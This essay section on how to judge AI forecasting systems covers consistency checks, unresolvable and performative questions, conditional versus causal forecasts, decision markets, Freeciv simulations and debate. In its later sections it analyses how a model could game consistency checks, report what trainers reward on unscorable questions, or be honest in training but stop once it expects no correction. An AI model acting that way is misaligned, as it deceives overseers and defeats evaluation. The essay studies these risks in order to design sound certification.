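As with calibration tests, someone can pass these checks without knowing anything about the events. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, rewording and expected-evidence checks. It also passes the movement test exactly, since its forecasts go from 50% straight to the outcome, and both movement and reduction are 0.25. It fails the conditional-probability check, because it gives 50% for two events both happening when its other answers imply 25%. But a forecaster who treats every basic question as an independent coin flip, and calculates the answers to the combined questions, would pass that check too, with a Brier score of 0.25 on the basic questions. Andrews and Sarkar give an even worse example, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by precisely 150%.

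Developers can also train a system to pass these checks. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that training against an arbitrage penalty removed the inconsistency the penalty measured and improved accuracy on factual statements, so such training isn't necessarily harmful. But the correlations between consistency and forecasting accuracy come mostly from models not known to have been trained on these checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well on the measure without forecasting better. They suggest using an adversary that keeps generating new checks that the model is likely to fail.

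How the certifier asks the questions also affects the measured inconsistency. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one request, GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost disappeared. Adding irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased it. A certifier should therefore write the questions after the developer has frozen the system, ask each one in a separate session, and use the same wording for every entrant.

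Comparing a system's consistency with a panel's is also difficult because the median of consistent forecasts can be inconsistent. Suppose three people forecast an election with three candidates, and each gives a 50% chance to a different pair. The median for every candidate is 50%, so the panel's forecasts add up to 150% even though each member's add up to 100%. The AI system would then score better on the checks for a reason unrelated to skill. Using the mean avoids this problem for probabilities that should add up to 100%, but not for conditional probabilities.

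A failed check can refute a claim about how close the forecasts are to the truth. Suppose a developer says that its system's expected Brier score is within 0.005 of the best possible on a set of questions and their negations. Negation gaps of 20 points on every pair would prove the developer wrong, however the questions resolve. Passing is only indirect evidence of accuracy. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely consistency correlates with accuracy, which researchers have measured among language models at short horizons. They haven't tested whether an AI system that is more consistent than a human panel is also more accurate.

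## Questions that never resolve

Researchers can check a forecaster's consistency without knowing outcomes, but they need resolved questions to learn how well consistency tracks accuracy. Some of the questions the foundation most wants answered will never resolve, and these fall into four kinds.

A *conditional* question asks what will happen if something else does, such as whether colds will halve by 2040 if the foundation funds the project. If the foundation turns the project down, nobody can score the forecast.

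A *counterfactual* question about the past asks what would have happened if someone had acted differently. For example, would colds have halved by now if the project had started in 2010? Because the project didn't start then, waiting won't reveal the answer.

Some outcomes would leave nobody able to check the forecast. Human extinction is the extreme case, but a war that destroyed health records would also prevent anyone from checking forecasts about disease.

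A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a newspaper announces that a bank is likely to fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money. People will learn whether the bank fails, but the question of whether it would have failed without the announcement will never resolve.

### When only one answer can be scored

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of human extinction by 2100 is 5%. The forecast can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 5% slightly and a forecast of 0% not at all. Forecasting 0% therefore gets the best score, whatever the forecaster believes.

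The problem also exists in milder forms. Let q be the chance that the forecaster believes, and suppose that the certifier manages to score the question with probability r<sub>1</sub> if the event happens and r<sub>0</sub> if it doesn't. The report with the best expected Brier score is

q r<sub>1</sub>/[q r<sub>1</sub> + (1 − q) r<sub>0</sub>],

which equals q only if r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>0</sub> are equal. If health records survive only half of the disasters in question, a forecaster who believes 10% does best by saying 5.3%. Organisers who cancel unclear questions create the same distortion if one answer tends to be harder to establish than the other. Panel-based scores avoid the distortion, but they penalise anyone who knows better than the panel.

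### Forecasts that change the outcome

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a bank run. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A published forecast of 30% lowers the chance to 24.6%, and one of 70% raises it to 71.8%. Only 10%, 60% and 90% are *fixed points*, forecasts that stay correct after publication.

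A proper scoring rule no longer rewards honesty here. The two best honest forecasts, 10% and 90%, both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. If the system announces 100% instead, the chance of a run rises to 94.6% and the system's expected score improves to 0.054, the best it can get.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. With only two possible outcomes and a limit on the forecast's influence, a certifier can design a score that brings the best report as close to a fixed point as desired. With three or more outcomes, this is impossible. Some training methods, such as repeatedly refitting a system to the outcomes that followed its previous forecasts, lead to fixed points, but the system could settle on 90% as easily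 as on 10%.

In a contest, the certifier can keep the forecasts secret until the questions resolve. But the foundation wants forecasts it can act on, and if a published forecast of 7% scares off the project's other funders, the forecast may cause the project to fail. A contest with secret forecasts can't measure that effect.

### Conditional is not causal

The foundation wants to know what difference its money would make, so it asks what will happen if it funds the project. These are separate questions, because the foundation's reasons for funding the project may also affect whether colds become half as common. For example, the foundation may see the results of an early vaccine trial before it decides, but the forecasters won't see them.

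| | Promising trial | Disappointing trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that the foundation funds the project | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that colds halve if it does | 30% | 2% |
| Chance that colds halve if it doesn't | 20% | 1% |

Funding the project raises the chance that colds halve by 3.7 percentage points, from 6.7% to 10.4%. Those are the chances if the foundation decides without looking at the trial. If it looks at the trial first, the chance is 24% when it funds the project and 3% when it doesn't. This 21-point gap is larger because a project the foundation chose to fund probably had a promising trial.

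In a contest on conditional questions, a forecaster who says 24% and 3% would beat one who says 10% and 7%, even though the second forecaster has answered the question the foundation meant. The first forecaster would win because 24% and 3% are the right answers to the questions as written.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* argued in 2015 that confounding is a problem for *futarchy*, the proposal to make decisions with conditional prediction markets, which cancel all bets if the condition isn't met. The blogger dynomight compares such markets to observational studies in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. A later dynomight essay, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, uses the example of a market on Tesla's share price if the board fires Elon Musk. Traders might think a new chief executive would do slightly better but still bet on a lower price, because the firing would suggest that the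 board's chair had turned against Musk and might damage the company to hurt him.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. In another example from the essay, the organisers will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price, and cancel bets on the other. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Coin A is the better choice on current information, but a trader should pay more for B, because if other traders find out that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

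One reader objected that this works only for bets that don't decide which coin gets flipped. If so, the best action may still have the highest price, although the prices of unlikely actions mean little. Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets in 1999, replied that the market and the decision should use the same kind of conditional, but he didn't say which kind. Even if the reader's objection means that some decisions based on these prices may still be sound, it doesn't help a certifier, because the probabilities themselves are what a certifier has to judge.

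A forecaster can also work out the causal answer by forecasting each case separately. If z stands for the trial result and anything else that affects both the decision and the outcome, then

P(colds halve if we fund) = Σ P(z) × P(colds halve, given funding and z).

With the table's numbers, this gives 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 2% = 10.4%. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested something like this to Alexander. Ten yes-or-no factors would require forecasts for 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. At least one company already does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster omits an important factor, and readers can't detect the omission from the forecasts alone.

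### Sometimes choosing the worse action

Forecasters can have a reason to lie when someone acts on their forecasts, even if the question is well written. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. A market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. The market pays forecasters only for improving on the previous forecast for the option the company picks.

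If the forecaster is honest, the company chooses wind, and the forecaster earns nothing because it has not improved the wind forecast. If the forecaster falsely says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the forecaster expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. An AI developer that needs to beat a human panel has the same incentive to steer the foundation towards projects on which its system disagrees most with the panel.

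In an earlier paper, Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, solve this by having the decision maker choose at random. Every action must have some chance of selection, and the score for the chosen action is

ordinary proper score/probability of choosing that action.

An action with a 10% chance of being chosen is scored a tenth as often, but its score is multiplied by ten, so the forecaster's expected total is the same as if every action were scored. Suppose the company picks the better-looking investment 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. An honest forecaster can now expect to gain 0.1 × (2/9)/0.1 = 2/9 from the solar correction. A forecaster who lies about wind can still expect to gain 2/9 on solar, but would lose 0.32 on wind, for a total of about −0.10.

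Chen and colleagues also prove that every scoring rule needs this randomness. If the company will never choose a particular action, two forecasters who disagree only about that action's outcome expect the same score from any given report, so no rule can make honesty strictly best for both.

The obvious drawback is that the company sometimes has to make the worse investment. Making that less likely lengthens the contest and raises the largest possible payment, because the score for an action with a 1% chance has to be multiplied by 100. Detecting a panel's error of ten percentage points at even odds takes about 620 resolved questions. If the foundation takes the action in question only 10% of the time, it must make about 6,200 decisions.

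Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who promises to risk hiring the slower of two developers is "simply not credible". But *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that forecasters only have to believe every action has some chance of being chosen. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that under certain conditions no lottery is necessary. If forecasters report simultaneously, without seeing one another's reports, they can't be sure which action the combined reports will favour, and that uncertainty can replace the lottery. A decision maker can also avoid randomness by asking a single expert only to recommend an action and paying the expert according to the result. That could help the foundation choose a project, but it gives the certifier no probabilities to score.

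I think small grants are the best place to try randomisation. A foundation that has more good applications than money could fund half of the borderline ones by lottery, which costs little because they are about equally promising. For each application, let Y be 1 if the project's goal comes about and 0 if it doesn't. With funding probability d, define

T = Y/d for a funded project, T = −Y/(1 − d) for an unfunded one.

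When d is one-half, T can only be 2, 0 or −2, so it provides almost no information about any single project. But its expected value is the true effect of funding, so T is an unbiased proxy for that effect, and squared distance from T is a proper score for forecasts of it. If every grant had the chances in the example above, it would take about 280 grants to show that a forecast of 3.7 points is better than one of 21, and about 16,000 to distinguish a forecast of 3.7 points from one of 6.

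### Worlds that can be replayed

In a simulation, the certifier can try every action. IARPA, which funded the tournaments behind superforecasting, also ran *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, a programme that looked for better ways to judge what would have happened under different circumstances. Since nobody can rerun history, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations. IARPA says the programme helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but gives no accuracy figures.

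The Forecasting Research Institute is now doing this with AI systems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the Civilization series, in which computer-controlled nations build cities, develop technology and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and predicts, for example, how many cities a nation will have at turn 240. The researchers then continue the game and score the forecast. To answer a causal question, they copy the saved game, change one thing and play on.

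Researchers have tried two changes to a game, switching a nation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They asked nine models for forecasts with and without telling them about the change, and compared both with what happened in the altered game. For all nine models, the forecasts made after being told were more accurate on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

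So the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction, but the adjusted forecasts may still have been poor. In a separate check with Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 with a meaningless condition added. With the republic condition, it was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the content of the change, not merely the word "if", affected the score. The result also suggests that the model was poor at predicting the effects of the change. Its adjustments may still have helped, since the unadjusted forecasts could have scored even worse in the altered game.

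The ordinary questions were hard as well. The nine models' average score was 0.205 at 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns, so at the longer horizons they would have done better by answering 50% every time. They could read the reports, because they answered questions about the current turn almost perfectly. They also greatly underestimated the chance that treasuries would end up low. At the longest horizons, about half of the outcomes fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts.

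Nobody yet knows how people compare. In a pilot, ten volunteers answered 24 questions, and their combined forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The 4,655 yes-or-no questions also come from only 11 games. If score differences within a game correlated at just 0.02, the questions would count as about 490 independent ones.

Replaying each game many times would help more than writing more questions about it. Lee and colleagues propose continuing the same game with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. Ten replays cut the variance due to luck to a tenth, so a contest that needed 620 independent questions needs 62. The event's frequency across replays is an unbiased proxy, unlike a later forecast. Measuring the effect of an action takes more replays. If the event has about an even chance with or without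 the action, estimating the effect with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 5,000 replays with the action and 5,000 without.

Accuracy in Freeciv may be a weak indicator of skill at forecasting real events. For 30 models, the rank correlation between accuracy in the game and accuracy on ForecastBench's dataset questions was 0.43, and accuracy in the game correlated about equally well with a general index of AI capability. The game also has fixed rules and opponents that follow simple programs. A simulation could show how much worse a forecaster does on causal questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander suggests, plausibly, that this gap may be similar in the real world, but nobody has tested this yet.

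There is little evidence from real questions. Staff at the Institute told Alexander in 2026 that they had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought current systems were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters. They were preparing a better test. Until its results come out, a certifier who finds that a system matches the best humans on ordinary questions shouldn't assume it also matches them on conditional ones.

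### Trust earned elsewhere

No lottery or simulation can settle what would have happened if the cold project had started in 2010. The certifier has only the forecaster's record on other questions and must decide how far that record applies to this one.

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called a piece of information *accessible* if somebody can check it, or if the simplest system that gets the checkable answers right would get this one right too. Everything else is *inaccessible information*, even if the AI system has it. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the idea with an imaginary world that invented machine learning before Newtonian mechanics. Its engineers could train a network to predict the planets' positions accurately many days ahead, but still have no way to extract an explanation of why the planets move as they do.

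Training rewards accuracy only on questions that resolve. Suppose one system always reports its best estimate, while another reports whatever answer will get the highest score from the people training it. On questions that resolve, the best estimate has the highest expected score, so both systems give the same forecasts. On questions that never resolve, the second system gives the answer people expect, or whatever else its training happened to favour.

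A track record doesn't help tell the two systems apart. Because they give identical forecasts, the likelihood ratio stays at 1. After a hundred thousand questions have resolved, the certifier should think the second kind of system exactly as likely as before any had resolved.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a worse possibility, in which a system predicts honestly during training but stops being honest once it expects no further correction. The problem can also arise without any planning by the system. If developers use human ratings to train it on questions without answers, it will learn to give answers that people rate highly.

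The case for trusting the system anyway is that forecasts of all kinds seem to draw on the same reasoning. To estimate whether a vaccine will pass its trial next year, a system has to know something about immunology, regulators and how often trials fail. It needs much the same knowledge to estimate what would have happened with an earlier start. Both answers are probabilities, so the system doesn't have to learn a new way to express what it knows, as it would if asked to explain its inner workings. Christiano thought a system trained to predict the next day might also predict the next year correctly, but he called this kind of transfer dicey and said he didn't know whether it would work for long-term predictions.

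The argument is stronger if the system can't tell which questions will be scored. If the foundation decides by lottery, any of the conditional questions might resolve, so a system that answers carelessly when it won't be scored can't tell when to do so. Chen and colleagues' requirement that every action have some chance of selection therefore also helps with trust. But the system can easily recognise a question about 2100 or about a different past. Even when scored questions are a random sample of all questions, they mostly guarantee average quality. If a system gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000, a contest with 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of including none of those answers.

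The strongest evidence against assuming that forecasting skill transfers to a new kind of question is that it has already failed to transfer in milder cases. Superforecasters with excellent records misjudged AI progress, and AI systems that did well on ordinary questions did worse on conditional ones. Neither failure required dishonesty. People could detect both failures because some questions of the new kind resolved.

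### A prior that people would accept

Christiano also proposed a remedy, *learning the prior*, in which people supply the prior instead of leaving it to the neural network. A *prior* is how plausible each possible explanation seems before one looks at the data. Many explanations fit any set of past events equally well, and a network may pick one that people would consider absurd. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports Christiano's view that networks go wrong on uncheckable questions because they have the "wrong universal prior".

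In the simplest version, the developer searches for a set of written background notes, Z, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

ln(prior probability people give to Z) + Σ ln(probability people give to each past outcome if they assume Z).

People then use the best notes to forecast a random sample of the new questions, and the AI system is trained on those forecasts to predict how people would forecast the rest. The system never has to extend its own patterns to an unfamiliar kind of question, because it learns from people's forecasts on questions of that kind.

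Suppose that 4 of 20 past disease programmes met their targets. According to one set of notes, about one programme in five succeeds, which gives the 20 outcomes a total log probability of −10.0. According to another, success depends on some coincidence in the programmes' names, which gives each actual outcome a probability of 99%, for a total of −0.2. On the data alone, the second explanation scores much higher. But if people assign the first a prior probability of one in ten and the second one in a million, adding the log priors brings the totals to −12.3 and −14.0, so the first explanation scores higher.

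The notes might have to be far too long for anyone to read, so Christiano suggested that AI systems could help people use them. He later wrote that, to compete with an ordinary network, the notes might have to look a lot like the network's parameters, which would make them very hard to understand.

The harder problem for certification is that a forecaster that is supposed to be better than people may owe part of its advantage to a better prior. People who don't share that prior can sometimes come to accept it because its predictions keep proving accurate. Suppose the system relies on an assumption to which people give one chance in 1,000, while they give a rival assumption one in two. The observed outcomes then have to be 500 times as likely under the system's assumption as under the rival before people consider the two equally probable. If the system's assumption correctly implies a 7% chance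 on each question and the rival implies 25%, that takes about 56 independent questions on average.

But if the two assumptions imply the same forecasts for everything that resolves, and differ only about events after 2100, the record will never favour either of them, and people will have to choose using their own prior. If the system's assumption is the true one, they will reject it and have no way to discover the mistake. They could adopt the system's prior anyway, because priors like it have worked in other fields. That may well be reasonable, but it again relies on trust earned elsewhere, this time in a prior instead of a forecast.

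### Splitting the question and debating it

A certifier can take less on trust by splitting a question into parts, some of which resolve soon. Suppose for simplicity that only a vaccine could halve the number of colds.

| Step | System | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| A vaccine passes its trials by 2030 | 40% | 50% |
| If so, half the population takes it by 2036 | 50% | 60% |
| If so, colds halve by 2040 | 35% | 83% |
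| All three | 7% | 25% |

The first step resolves in 2030, and the second in 2036 if there is a vaccine. Over many such projects, the certifier could score the system and the panel on these steps long before 2040. But the two nearly agree on these steps, and about two-thirds of their disagreement, measured in logarithms, comes from the last one. If the certifier approved the system for its record on the first two steps, the approval would mostly concern questions that hardly affect the choice between 7% and 25%.

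Splitting a question into steps can also add errors. If a forecaster overestimates the probability of each of four steps by 10%, the product is 46% too high. The certifier's list of steps may also leave out other ways for the event to happen, such as better ventilation.

Debate can help with the last step. Two forecasters, or two AI systems assigned to opposite sides, argue about why they disagree and look for mistakes in each other's cases. If the system says that cold viruses mutate too quickly for the vaccine to work for long, and the panel cites a study to the contrary, the judge only has to check what the study found and doesn't need to know the chance that colds will halve.

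But length can impress human judges and plausible explanations can mislead AI judges, as earlier experiments showed. In a debate, an opponent who points out errors might reduce these problems, but would miss errors that both sides share, and two AI systems trained on the same text could share many. Christiano doubted that debate would be enough on its own, because some of what a system knows might never come up in one.

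Debate seems most useful for finding new questions that will resolve. If the system and the panel disagree because of mutation, both can forecast how well the vaccine still protects people two years after they receive it. If they disagree about how infections spread, they can forecast what will happen in the first city where half the population has taken it. Both questions could resolve years before 2040, and they concern the step where the two forecasts differ most.
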